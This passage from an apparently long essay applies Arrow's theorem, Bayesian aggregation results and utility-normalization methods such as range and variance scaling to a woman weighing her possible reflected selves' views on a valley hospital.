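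She could also assume that some combinations of preferences won't occur. Suppose her possible selves differ only in how much building they want in the valley, and each likes an option less the further it is from her favorite amount. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such selves never produces a cycle, and that the middle self's favorite wins. This might suit a person whose reflected selves differ by degree. It doesn't help reconcile self A with self B, because self B has more than half of the probability and so is the middle of the endpoint distribution.

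### Sen's extension

The selves' utility functions contain more information than their rankings, such as the fact that self B considers q exactly halfway between p and r. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this extra information doesn't get around Arrow's theorem if nobody can compare the selves' units. Sen replaced the rankings with utility functions and required that changing any self's unit or zero point leave the combined ranking unchanged. No rule satisfies both this requirement and Arrow's conditions.

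This is because independence excludes most of the information in utilities. By rescaling self B's utilities, we can turn her 0.5 for q and 1 for r into 0.99 and 1, or into 0 and 50, so we can't tell from these two numbers alone whether she cares a little or a lot about getting r instead of q. If we also used her utility for p, we could tell that the step from q to r is half as large as the step from p to r. But under independence, the ranking of q against r can't depend on anyone's utility for p. We can use only which of the two utilities is larger for each self, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Sen concluded that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", where cardinality means that utilities measure differences as well as order.

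One way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to compare the selves' units of utility. Once the woman has fixed the exchange rate k, she can rank q against r by a weighted sum of the selves' utilities for those two options. This method satisfies independence and all of Arrow's other conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider using richer information of this kind the most promising way to avoid the impossibility.

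The other way to avoid the impossibility is to give up independence. The Borda count scores an option by how many options each self ranks below it. Range normalization sets each self's best option to 1 and worst to 0 before adding. Neither method needs an exchange rate, but both can change how two options rank against each other when a third is added or removed.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks independence is not very plausible for the selves of one person. Critics of the Borda count usually complain that voters can cheat by ranking a rival's favorite last. A person's selves don't submit ballots, so they can't misreport their preferences. At most, someone who wants to be a police officer might train herself to dislike being a librarian, which her future selves would prefer, and Pettigrew doubts that people can easily do this. He still rejects the Borda count when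 utilities are available, because the number of options ranked between two options is a poor guide to how much the difference between them matters.

Many economists once thought that dictatorship was the only alternative to comparisons between people, but opinion has shifted since the 1970s, and most now think that giving up independence works as well. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that the older view was closer to the truth than it now seems. Rescaling preserves ratios of differences, so the step between q and r covers half of self B's range and all of self A's on any scale. A rule that uses these shares therefore compares the selves, even though it never compares their units. This seems right, and it means that the woman can't avoid comparison by choosing a normalization. She would still need a reason to think that an equal share of the range matters equally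 to both selves.

Grading has the same difficulty. If every self graded the options as excellent, good or poor, the woman could rank them by their median grade, which satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a similar theorem applies if the selves may have different standards for each grade. Multiplying utilities also avoids Sen's theorem without comparable units, but only if each utility function has a meaningful zero, which preferences over gambles don't provide.

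### One person with one distribution

Independence and unrestricted domain both concern preferences that people might have had. An election needs a procedure that works whatever the voters want, but the woman has a single endpoint distribution, and her selves' values are part of what defines them. If self A cared about health care instead of wilderness, she wouldn't be self A. The philosopher Susan Hurley made a similar objection about moral values that conflict within one person's deliberation. Unlike a voter, a value such as kindness can rank a given set of options in only one way.

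This objection holds if the woman already knows how her reflection would turn out. But she might want to choose a rule before she runs the reflection procedure, so that she can't pick one to suit the result. She would then have to identify her selves by their histories, such as "the self who nursed first", without knowing what they will want. Arrow defended unrestricted domain on similar grounds, because he wanted a procedure to adopt before anyone knew people's preferences.

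The theorem also has versions for a single fixed set of preferences. Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, published the first ones in 1976. Independence rules nothing out when there is only one set of preferences, so these theorems use *neutrality* instead. If the selves' preferences between one pair of options match their preferences between another pair, neutrality requires the combined ranking to treat both pairs the same way.

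Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, give a very short proof for two people. It assumes that both prefer one option to another and disagree about how each of these compares with a third. In the original valley table, self A is merely indifferent between p and q, but the same reasoning works if we use the stronger Pareto condition from Harsanyi's theorem:

1. Self A prefers q to r and p to r, and self B prefers r in both cases. By neutrality, q must compare with r in the same way as p does.
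2. If q tied with r, then p would tie with r too, so p and q would tie with each other. But q must be above p, because self B prefers it and self A doesn't mind. So q and r can't tie.
3. If q is above r, self A wins, and by neutrality she wins every disagreement. The ranking is q, p, r, s. If r is above q, self B wins every disagreement, and the ranking is r, q, s, p.

A fixed distribution therefore doesn't help a woman who accepts neutrality. But neutrality is a much less attractive condition than independence, because it rules out considering how much is at stake. For self B, moving from p to r is worth twice as much as moving from q to r. With k = 1, the weighted averages are 0.7 for q, 0.6 for r, 0.4 for p and 0.3 for s. Self A wins between q and r, and self B wins between p and r. This violates neutrality, but for a good reason, since self B has more to gain in the second choice.

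The economist Paul Samuelson attacked neutrality with an example about 100 chocolates. Two hungry people each want all of them, and person 1 has the whole box. Many people would think that giving person 2 one chocolate is an improvement. But this means siding with person 2 in a disagreement, so by neutrality we must side with person 2 in every other disagreement, and person 2 ends up with the whole box. Feldman and Serrano reply that majority voting satisfies neutrality, so nobody should dismiss neutrality lightly. This defense works better for elections, where nobody measures the strength of preferences, than for a woman who knows her selves' utility functions.

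The word "dictator" also means less when preferences are fixed. If k is 0.6, the averages are 0.6 for r, 0.54 for q, 0.3 for s and 0.24 for p. This ranking agrees with every strict preference self B has, so self B counts as a dictator under the single-profile definition. The same is true whenever k is below 0.75, and self A becomes the dictator when k is above 1.5. The economist Aanund Hylland observed that this is not necessarily wrong, since someone may just happen to be on the winning side every time. The woman has more reason to object to a rule under which one self would win however little that self had at stake.

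### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far the selves have disagreed only about values. Suppose reflection could lead to either of two other selves, who also disagree about facts. A trust has offered to take over the valley and will either keep it wild or build a hospital there. Let E be the event that the trust keeps the valley wild. Self 1 loves wilderness and is 90% sure of E, while self 2 wants a hospital and is 90% sure the trust will build one. The utilities below are on a common scale, and refusing the offer is worth 0 to both selves.

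| | Probability of E | Utility if E | Utility if not E | Expected utility of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Self 2 | 0.1 | −2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Averaged beliefs and utilities | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Self 1 expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 from accepting the offer. Self 2 has the probabilities and utilities reversed, so it also expects 0.7, and both would accept. But if the woman averages their beliefs and averages their utilities, the offer's expected utility is −0.5, so she refuses it.

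Different weights don't help much. If self 1 has weight *w* in both averages and self 2 has the rest, the score is

4.8w² − 4.8w + 0.7

This is positive only if w is below about 0.18 or above about 0.82, so the woman respects her selves' agreement only if she nearly ignores one of them.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another. Under these conditions, the group's beliefs must be those of a single member, a dictator. This conflict is between beliefs and values, so it is separate from the incompatibilities among ways of pooling probabilities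 alone.

A simplified argument shows where the trouble comes from. As in Harsanyi's theorem, respecting unanimity leads to a weighted sum of the selves' expected utilities. Consider a bet that yields some outcome *z* if E happens and leaves things as they are otherwise. If the selves' weights are *a* and *b*, its value is

a × P₁(E) × u₁(z) + b × P₂(E) × u₂(z)

If the combined ranking obeys expected utility theory, this must equal a single probability of E multiplied by the combined utility of z:

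P(E) × (a × u₁(z) + b × u₂(z))

Suppose z is something only self 1 cares about, so u₂(z) is 0. The two expressions are equal only if P(E) is self 1's probability, 0.9. If only self 2 cares about z, P(E) has to be 0.1. P(E) can't be both, so either the selves must agree about E or one of them must have no weight.

Broome calls his version of this result the Probability Agreement Theorem. If a combined ranking obeys expected utility theory and respects unanimity, the selves and the combined ranking must all assign the same probability to every event. In 1995 Mongin proved a related theorem that doesn't require the woman to combine beliefs and values separately. Pettigrew reports that, by this theorem, for many sets of preferences no ranking that respects unanimity could come from any probabilities and utilities.

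The woman could keep the Pareto condition and give up expected utility theory. She would average her selves' expected utilities, get 0.7 and accept the offer. But her selves' average utility would be −0.5 whether the trust ran a wild valley or a hospital, so she would refuse the offer if she found out in advance which it would be. She would accept only because she didn't know, and would have a reason to avoid finding out.

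It seems better to give up the Pareto condition in cases like this. Self 1 would accept only if the probability of E were above 2/3, and self 2 only if it were below 1/3. No single probability would lead both to accept, so they agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the trust.

A reflection procedure that gave the selves full information would remove the problem. If both selves knew what the trust would do, one would accept and the other would refuse, and there would be no agreement to respect. If the trust hadn't decided yet, they could at least know the chances. But many procedures give much less than full information, and two selves with the same evidence might still interpret it differently. The woman also has to decide today, without knowing everything her selves would know.

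Another way to avoid the impossibility is to limit the Pareto condition to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that a condition suitably limited in this way makes the combined utility a weighted average of individual utilities and the combined belief a weighted average of individual beliefs. Their condition would apply if the trust were going to decide by tossing a fair coin, but not when the selves disagree about what the trust will do. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) also requires the group to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and keeps only a minimal Pareto condition. The result is a weighted arithmetic average for values and a geometric one for beliefs. In the trust example, both kinds of average put the probability of E at 0.5, so the woman would refuse the offer.

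### Which attitudes to combine

Pettigrew treats these difficulties as a choice among three kinds of attitude that the woman could combine: her selves' preferences, their expected utilities for each option, or their beliefs and utilities separately. Preferences leave out too much because they don't record how strongly each self favors an option. Suppose three selves value the first option at 10, 4 and 7 and the second at 1, 5 and 3. Three other selves value the first option at 5, 1 and 6 and the second at 4, 10 and 4. In both groups, the first and third selves prefer the first option and the second self prefers the second, but the average favors the first option in the first group and the second option in the second group.

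Expected utilities include this information, but they can hide the fact that people agree for opposite reasons. Pettigrew compares this to an emergency in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as floodwater rises. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. One rescuer is certain that the miners are in shaft A, and the other is certain that they are in shaft B. Both therefore think that blocking one of the shafts is better than blocking neither. But if we give their beliefs equal weight, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, so it is better to block neither. A sensible compromise can therefore reject something that everyone believes. This doesn't violate the Pareto condition, because the rescuers disagree about which shaft to block.

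He concludes that when one attitude provides the reasons for another, we should combine the reasons first. For the woman, this means combining beliefs and utilities separately and accepting that she will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

The philosopher Matthias Hild found that the result of this method can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we describe the outcome of accepting only as "the trust takes over", each self is certain of it and gives it a utility of 0.7, so the average favors accepting. If we divide that outcome into the trust keeping the valley wild and the trust building a hospital, the average is −0.5. Hild constructed an example in which the choice reverses with each finer description, without end, so the woman can't always settle the matter by using the finest one.

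Pettigrew admits that his own rule is open to this objection but believes he can answer it. His rule averages the utilities of a person's selves but uses only the person's present beliefs. All of the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the person relies on the best evidence she has now. They have no such shared goal for their values, so a self could reasonably complain if the person ignored that self's values.

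This approach can work for the woman if she also recalculates her selves' expected utilities with her own probabilities. If she gives E a probability of 0.5, accepting is worth −0.5 to each self, so the selves agree that she should refuse, and dividing up the outcomes no longer changes the result. To do this, she has to separate what each self wants from what it believes. That can be hard because, as Broome points out, almost nothing is a final outcome. Even self 1's fondness for a wild valley may depend on beliefs about what will happen there.

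The table shows which condition each family of rules gives up.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Always follow the same self | Non-dictatorship |
| Majority comparison of each pair | A ranking that never goes in a circle |
| Unanimity rule | A complete ranking |
| Borda count or range normalization | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Weighted sum with an exchange rate | Avoiding comparisons between the selves' units |
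| Averaging expected utilities when beliefs differ | A single probability for each event |
| Averaging beliefs and utilities separately | The Pareto condition for gambles |

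## Scaling by range, variance and other statistics

The choice between q and r depends on the exchange rate k, which neither self's preferences determine. A normalization rule sets k without anyone having to judge how much a wild valley matters compared with a hospital. It rescales each self's utilities so that some measure of their spread, such as the gap between the highest and lowest, is the same for every self.

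For the valley, this takes four steps:

1. List the options and give each a weight. To begin with, all four count equally.
2. Choose a statistic that measures how spread out a self's utilities are.
3. Divide each self's utilities by that self's value of the statistic.
4. Multiply the results by the selves' probabilities and add.

The division removes the arbitrary unit. If someone doubles every number in self B's column, self B's spread doubles too, and the two changes cancel. The exchange rate is therefore

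k = spread of self B's utilities / spread of self A's utilities

Six statistics have serious defenders or a place in the debate:

- *Range* is the best option's utility minus the worst option's.
- *Max-mean* is the best option's utility minus the average.
- *Mean-min* is the average minus the worst option's utility.
- *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. Making variances equal means dividing by the square root of the variance, the standard deviation.
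- *Mean absolute difference* is the average gap between two options drawn at random, where the same option may come up twice.
- *Mean deviation from the median* is the average distance from the middle value.

| Statistic | Self A | Self B | k | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | q |
| Max-mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | q |
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | q |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | tie |
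| Standard deviation (variance) | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.707 | r |
| Mean deviation from the median | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | r |

The results differ because self A rates every option either 1 or 0, while self B puts two of the four in the middle. These middle ratings don't affect the range, but they lower the last three statistics for self B. Dividing by a smaller number gives self B more influence.

Scaling by variance gives a very close result, with option q scoring 1.65 and r scoring 1.70. Option r scores higher only if self A's probability is below 0.414, so the rule's choice would switch from r to q if 42 of 100 simulated runs of the woman's reflection ended in self A instead of 41. The standard error for 100 runs is 0.049, more than three times the margin of 0.014 between self A's probability of 0.4 and that threshold. She would need about 4,750 independent runs for the margin to equal two standard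 errors.

### The principle of equal say

Economists call range normalization the zero-one rule. In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version for moral theories, the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". In any situation, each theory's best available action counts as equally right, and each theory's worst as equally wrong. If a theory ranks all the actions equally, Lockhart treats them all as maximally right on that theory.

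Other rules look just as fair. Sen pointed out in 1970 that we could set each person's worst option to 0 and the *sum* of their utilities to 1, which is equivalent to mean-min normalization when everyone faces the same number of options. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why Lockhart hadn't equalized the mean and the maximum.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that the choice needn't be arbitrary if we know what normalization is for. They propose a *principle of equal say*: if someone gives two moral theories equal credence, the theories should have equal influence over that person's decisions. They mainly discuss uncertainty between moral theories, but the same mathematics applies to reflected selves.

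Their first example uses average and total utilitarianism. Suppose we put the two on a common scale by assuming that they agree about worlds with only one person. In a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's well-being by one unit is then worth 1 on the average view and eight billion on the total view. Someone nearly certain of the average view would still have to follow the total view in almost every decision about population. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every such decision. In both cases, the choice of scale largely determines the result, and the person's credences make little difference.

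They then use the principle to test the older rules, and max-mean and mean-min both fail. One theory might hold that 99 options are equally good and one is terrible. A second theory might reverse every preference of the first, so that 99 options are equally bad and one is wonderful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between maximum and mean is 0.01 for the first theory and 0.99 for the second. Max-mean normalization therefore gives the first theory 99 times as much weight as the second, and mean-min does the opposite. Nothing about the theories seems to justify this, since they differ only in the direction of their preferences.

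The case against range normalization uses the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with limits on value. The upper limit is the value of ten billion happy lives, and the lower limit is the value of ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as a fall from the upper limit to the lower one is on the utilitarian theory.

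If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian range is worth roughly 20 billion happy lives, and saving a family of four is worth about 4 / 20 billion, or 0.0000000002, of that range. Lying loses the whole absolutist range. After weighting by credence, the case against lying is about 50 million times as strong as the case for it. Even with a credence of 0.000001% in the absolutist theory, Sophie would have to tell the truth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this result incredible and treat it as a reason to reject range normalization.

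Scaling by variance can do much better here. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, and the standard deviation of the options on the utilitarian theory is ten lives. Lying is then 2 standard deviations worse than not lying on the absolutist theory, and saving the family is 0.4 standard deviations better on the utilitarian theory. Weighted by credence, the loss is 0.02 and the gain is 0.396, so Sophie should lie.

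However, this depends on how much weight we give to extreme options. If options at the limits of ten billion lives have a combined weight of one in a million, the utilitarian standard deviation is at least ten million lives, because variance squares distances. Saving four people is then worth almost nothing again, and Sophie has to tell the truth. At 1% credence, Sophie may lie only if the extreme options have a combined weight below about four in ten quadrillion. So variance normalization avoids the Sophie problem only if we treat extreme options as extraordinarily unlikely. This further assumption may be reasonable for a person's own choices.

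### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. In the first, a utility function is a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. Self A is the point (1, 1, 0, 0) and self B is (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5). A self indifferent among all the options would have four equal coordinates, and all such points lie on one line. A self on that line has no influence, since adding the same number to every option's utility never changes a choice. We can therefore measure a self's influence by its distance from the line, and rescale the utility functions until they are all equally far from it.

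In the valley example, the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is a nearest point on the line for both selves. Self A differs from it by 0.5 on every option. Self B differs by 0.5 on p and r and by nothing on q and s. The exchange rate then depends on how we measure distance:

- *Ordinary (Euclidean) distance* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Self A's is √(4 × 0.25) = 1 and self B's is √(2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.707, so k is 0.707. This always agrees with variance.
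- *Adding up the differences*, as if walking along city blocks, gives 2 for self A and 1 for self B, so k is 0.5. This always agrees with mean deviation from the median.
- *Taking the largest single difference* gives 0.5 for both, so k is 1. This always agrees with range.

The argument rules out max-mean and mean-min but leaves a family of distances. The paper mentions, in favor of the Euclidean distance, that it treats all directions in the space equally. This is convenient in physics, where nothing depends on which way we point the axes. It is less clear why it should matter when each axis is a separate option, and the authors accept that the geometry alone doesn't establish variance as the right choice.

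Their second argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one more vote decides an election. Imagine that we don't know how a person's credence is divided among theories, and we add a very small amount of credence in one theory. The addition makes a difference only if two leading options were almost tied. The further apart the theory places those two options, the more ties it can break, so its chance of being decisive is proportional to

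|u(x) − u(y)|

The mean absolute difference is the average gap in value between two options, taken over all pairs. It is the statistic to equalize if equal say means an equal chance of deciding the outcome.

But a theory's influence also depends on how much better the new choice is by that theory's own standards. The improvement is again u(x) − u(y), so the expected gain is proportional to

(u(x) − u(y))²

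The squared difference between two options' values, averaged over all pairs, is exactly twice the variance. For self A the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, and for self B they are 0.25 and 0.125. Measuring a theory's gain requires a common scale, which is what we were trying to find, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the same scale to be used for measuring gains and making decisions. They prove that only variance normalization meets this requirement and gives every theory the same expected gain.

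This is the better of the two arguments, because it connects the statistic to decisions. But the proof assumes that every option is equally likely to lead before we add the extra credence, and that the chance of one option being available doesn't depend on which others are. These assumptions suit someone who has to adopt a rule before knowing anything about their reflected selves. The woman already knows that she has two selves and roughly how likely each is. For her, a little more probability for self A changes the decision only near a particular threshold, and she can learn little about her own distribution from an average over all the ones she might have had.

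Even so, variance is the only statistic that both arguments support, and the authors tentatively conclude that it is the best of its kind.

### The case for range

Economists have done more than philosophers to defend the range. They call normalizing by range and then adding *relative utilitarianism*. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens 1999) shows that it is the only rule that satisfies certain weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives so that the combined ranking can respond to the strength of preferences. The paper starts from the observation that we can judge how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparing both with further options.

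Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, offer a simpler proof. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and ask how a decision-maker would trade one person's best outcome against another's. For the valley, the question is how much probability she would move from self A's best option to self A's worst in return for moving a small amount from self B's worst to self B's best. Three conditions then make the trade one for one:

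- *Separability:* the rate of trade between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- *Invariance:* the rate doesn't change when people merely revise their view of a redundant option, meaning one that everybody considers equivalent to some gamble over the others.
- *Anonymity:* the rule treats everyone alike.

Scaling by variance violates the invariance condition. Suppose the woman's list also includes a cottage hospital in the valley. Both selves consider it as good as a coin toss between r and s, so self A rates it 0 and self B rates it 0.75. Scaling by variance then gives k = 0.677 for the five options and selects r. New plans persuade both selves that the cottage hospital is as good as a 96% chance of r and a 4% chance of s, which raises self B's rating to 0.98. Now k is 0.755 and the rule selects q, although neither self has changed her mind about q or r and neither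 wants the cottage hospital. Scaling by range gives k = 1 in both cases.

The proof itself doesn't cover the valley. It requires at least three people, more than six times as many options as people, and, for each person, some choice that they care about and everyone else is indifferent to. This last requirement excludes the natural way of including probabilities, which would replace the woman's two selves with ten equally likely ones, four identical to self A and six to self B.

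A different proof works with a single fixed set of preferences and as few as two people. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one condition to Harsanyi's. It applies when two people have opposite preferences between two options and everyone else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, measured as shares of each person's range, the combined ranking must place the two options equally. Options p and r are such a case, because moving from p to r takes self A from her best option to her worst and self B from her worst to her best. If the selves were equally likely, the woman would have to be indifferent between p and r, which is possible only if k is 1.

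The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the decision to measure strength by shares of the range. Karni and Weymark openly describe this decision as a normative judgment that treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they do not.

### Duplicates and irrelevant events

Stuart Armstrong worked on normalization with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but he came away with more respect for the range. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he calls it the "dumbest" of the methods and finds that it has the best formal properties. A companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, compares five methods, leaving out deviation from the median:

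| Property | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Mean absolute difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite preferences get the same scale | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Duplicate options make no difference | yes | no | no | no | no |
| An irrelevant event makes no difference when nothing else could have happened | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| An irrelevant event makes no difference when something else could have happened | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

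Duplicates are easy to produce by accident. Suppose an architect offers two designs for the large hospital, and neither self cares which one gets built. If the woman lists both, there are five options, and scaling by variance gives k = 0.764 instead of 0.707. The rule then favors q instead of the hospital, because the second design puts another option at the top of self B's scale, which widens self B's spread and reduces her influence.

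Weighting the options can fix this. If the two designs share the weight of one option, k returns to 0.707. Armstrong agrees that duplicates matter less once the options have weights. The woman then has to decide which options count as the same, much like the problem she had in grouping similar reflected selves.

Irrelevant events cause more serious trouble. Suppose a commission will ask the woman either whether to protect a distant forest, which only self A cares about, or whether to pay for a nurse, which only self B cares about. Each question has a probability of one half. On the question she cares about, each self assigns a utility of 1 to the answer she wants and 0 to the other. The woman plans her answer to each question in advance. Half of the possible plans have an expected utility of 0.5 for self A, and the other half have 0. The same is true for self B, so k is 1 under every method.

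She could also plan to answer the nurse question differently on wet and dry days, which are equally likely. This gives her eight plans instead of four. Self B's expected utility is 0 for two of them, 0.25 for four and 0.5 for two. More of them are in the middle, so the standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.177, and k falls from 1 to 0.707. If she distinguished ten equally likely kinds of weather, k would be 0.32. Self B would then have gained a great deal of influence, even though neither self cares about the weather. The range of Self B's expected utility is 0.5 in every version.

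Armstrong considers this a big worry, because nobody could scale by variance without deciding how finely to describe events that don't matter. This objection seems more damaging than the one about duplicates. A sensible weighting would still have to assign a much lower probability to a plan with different answers for wet and dry days than to one with the same answer for both, and it isn't obvious how much lower.

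A weakness of the range is that it depends entirely on the two most extreme options. One commenter on Armstrong's post complained that very far-fetched possibilities would then determine a person's behavior. The commenter suggested instead giving a dollar, or a small share of everything a person owns, the same value under each set of values. Armstrong replied that the value of a dollar reflects only the local situation, while the range reflects all of a person's values.

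Variance also has the practical advantage that we can estimate it from a random sample of options, whereas finding the range requires searching for the best and worst. But a sample of a thousand options will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million catastrophe. Such options can account for most of the true variance, in which case the estimate would be badly wrong.

### Which options count

All the methods are sensitive to which options are listed, even options such as p and s, which the woman has no reason to choose. The table shows k and the resulting choice after she crosses out p, s or both.

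| Statistic | All four options | Without s | Without p | Only q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 (q) | 1 (q) | 0.5 (r) | 0.5 (r) |
| Max-mean | 1 (q) | 1.5 (q) | 0.5 (r) | 0.5 (r) |
| Mean-min | 1 (q) | 0.75 (tie) | 0.5 (r) | 0.5 (r) |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.75 (tie) | 1 (q) | 0.5 (r) | 0.5 (r) |
| Variance | 0.707 (r) | 0.866 (q) | 0.5 (r) | 0.5 (r) |
| Deviation from the median | 0.5 (r) | 1 (q) | 0.5 (r) | 0.5 (r) |

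Removing s, the small clinic in the valley, changes the choice under variance scaling from r to q. Removing p, the wild valley with no clinic, changes the choice under range scaling from q to r, because p is self B's worst option and without it her utilities run only from 0.5 to 1.

Someone could also manipulate the list to help one self by adding a proposal the other would hate. For example, a friend who wants the valley to stay wild could add a proposal to close every clinic in the region, which self B rates at −3 and self A at 0. Self B's range is then 4 instead of 1, so k is 4, and q wins even if self A's probability is only 0.12.

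Arrow knew about this problem and called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" (quoted in Gonczarowski and Segev 2024, *Quantifying Inefficiency*). Dhillon and Mertens avoid it by assuming that the list includes the best and worst options each person could ever face. This would stop the friend's trick, but k would then depend on the worst thing that could possibly happen by each self's standards, and the woman would have to know what that is.

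Gonczarowski and Segev prefer to take the range over undominated options only. An option is undominated if no other option or gamble is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. They replace Arrow's independence with a milder condition: removing options must not change how far apart the remaining ones are, as long as each person's best option and worst undominated option stay equally good for that person. Only scaling by this narrower range satisfies that condition and five others, including Pareto and equal treatment. With this scaling, p, s and the friend's proposal cannot affect the result.

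In the valley, only q, r and gambles between them are undominated. Self A's range is 1 and self B's is 0.5, so k is 0.5 and the woman chooses r. With just two such options, though, the rule just follows the likelier self, because each self's favorite becomes 1 and the other option becomes 0, whatever the original utilities were.

An undominated option can also have no chance of winning, yet still decide which of the other options wins. Suppose the woman could extend the wilderness by closing the town's only health post. Self A rates this option at 1.2 and self B rates it at −1. No other option is as good for self A, so this one is undominated. Including it makes the ranges 1.2 and 2, which raises k to 1.67 and makes q win. In self B's units, q scores 0.97, r scores 0.6 and the new option scores 0.2.

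### Narrow and broad normalization

So far, the woman has rescaled her selves' utilities using only the options in front of her. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this *narrow* normalization, and Lockhart's rule is an example. *Broad* normalization instead sets one scale for all the decisions a person might face, so that each self's utilities have the same expected range or variance across those decisions.

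They prefer the broad kind, partly because narrow rules can rank x above y, y above z and z above x in three separate choices. Their more important reason is that narrow rules treat every decision as equally important under every theory. Telling a harmless lie may be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a follower of Kant, who held that lying is always wrong. A rule that rescales the stakes for each decision can't represent that difference.

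The valley example shows how much this matters. Suppose the woman expects ten decisions, one of which is about the valley. Self A's utilities have a range of 1 in the valley decision and 0.1 in each of the other nine, while self B's have a range of 1 in all ten. The average range is (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19 for self A and 1 for self B, so broad range normalization gives k ≈ 5.3, and option q wins easily. Self A has little influence over the other nine decisions but a lot over the valley decision, which she cares about most.

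This seems an improvement, but it requires much more information, because the woman has to know roughly where each option stands among all the options she might ever face. The authors accept that broad methods are harder to use, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which needn't be a procedure anyone can follow. That distinction is fair for a theory of rightness, but the woman still needs an estimate of k before she decides about the valley.

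Broad normalization also requires a *measure* over options, a set of weights for how much each possible option counts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the person's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities they would assign before taking any evidence into account. If the measure were instead the person's current beliefs about which options they will face, the scale would change whenever they made a decision or learned something. The person could then choose an option while knowing that choosing it would change the scale and make them regret it. A fundamental prior never changes, but few people could say what theirs is.

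A fixed scale creates a different problem when new information changes the stakes. A commenter on Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date* (2019) described someone who normalizes total utilitarianism against other views while unsure how large the universe is. If the universe turns out to be far bigger than expected, this person will put nearly all their effort into total utilitarianism, and almost none if it turns out smaller. Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each possible size, but noticed that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

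In the same post, Armstrong tries to do without a measure. He had long liked max-mean because it gives each set of values an equal chance to move the outcome from a random option toward the one it ranks highest. But he doubts that "a random option" is well defined. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it is unclear whether to count two options or twenty-one. A random choice would also include things that no version of the person would do.

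He therefore replaces it with a *random dictator*, who picks one set of values according to its probability and does what is best by those values. Each self's utilities are then divided by the gap between her best option and what she can expect from the random dictator. For the valley, suppose that self A would choose q if she were picked. The random dictator then yields q with probability 0.4 and r with probability 0.6:

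Self A's gap: 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6

Self B's gap: 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.2

This gives k = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33, so the woman chooses r. However, self A is indifferent between p and q. If she would choose p instead, self B's gap is 0.4 and k is 0.67. The woman still chooses r, but the exchange rate has doubled because of how self A breaks a tie.

A bigger flaw, which Armstrong himself points out, is that the rule counts probability twice. A likely self expects to do well under the random dictator, so her gap is small and dividing by it increases her weight. The rule then multiplies that weight by her probability. When two selves want different options, this squares the odds, so self A's influence relative to self B's is 4 to 9 instead of 2 to 3. Armstrong considers fixes such as replacing the probabilities with their square roots, but finds that they all make the result jump, either as a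 probability approaches zero or as two sets of values become identical.

### Whether a value system is owed equal say

All these methods assume that no set of values should have more influence than another merely because of its scale. One objection is that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. It is hard to see how anyone could be unfair to Kantianism, except perhaps by believing in it less than the evidence warrants. On this view, if a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should represent it that way, even if other theories then outweigh it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories really compare.

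The objection has some force for reflected selves too. Suppose one path of reflection would make the woman serene. This third self would be almost perfectly content with anything that happened to the valley, but would slightly prefer the small clinic. Normalization would stretch that slight preference until it had the same spread as self A's love of the wilderness. If the serene self really cares less, the woman would be giving too much weight to a very weak concern.

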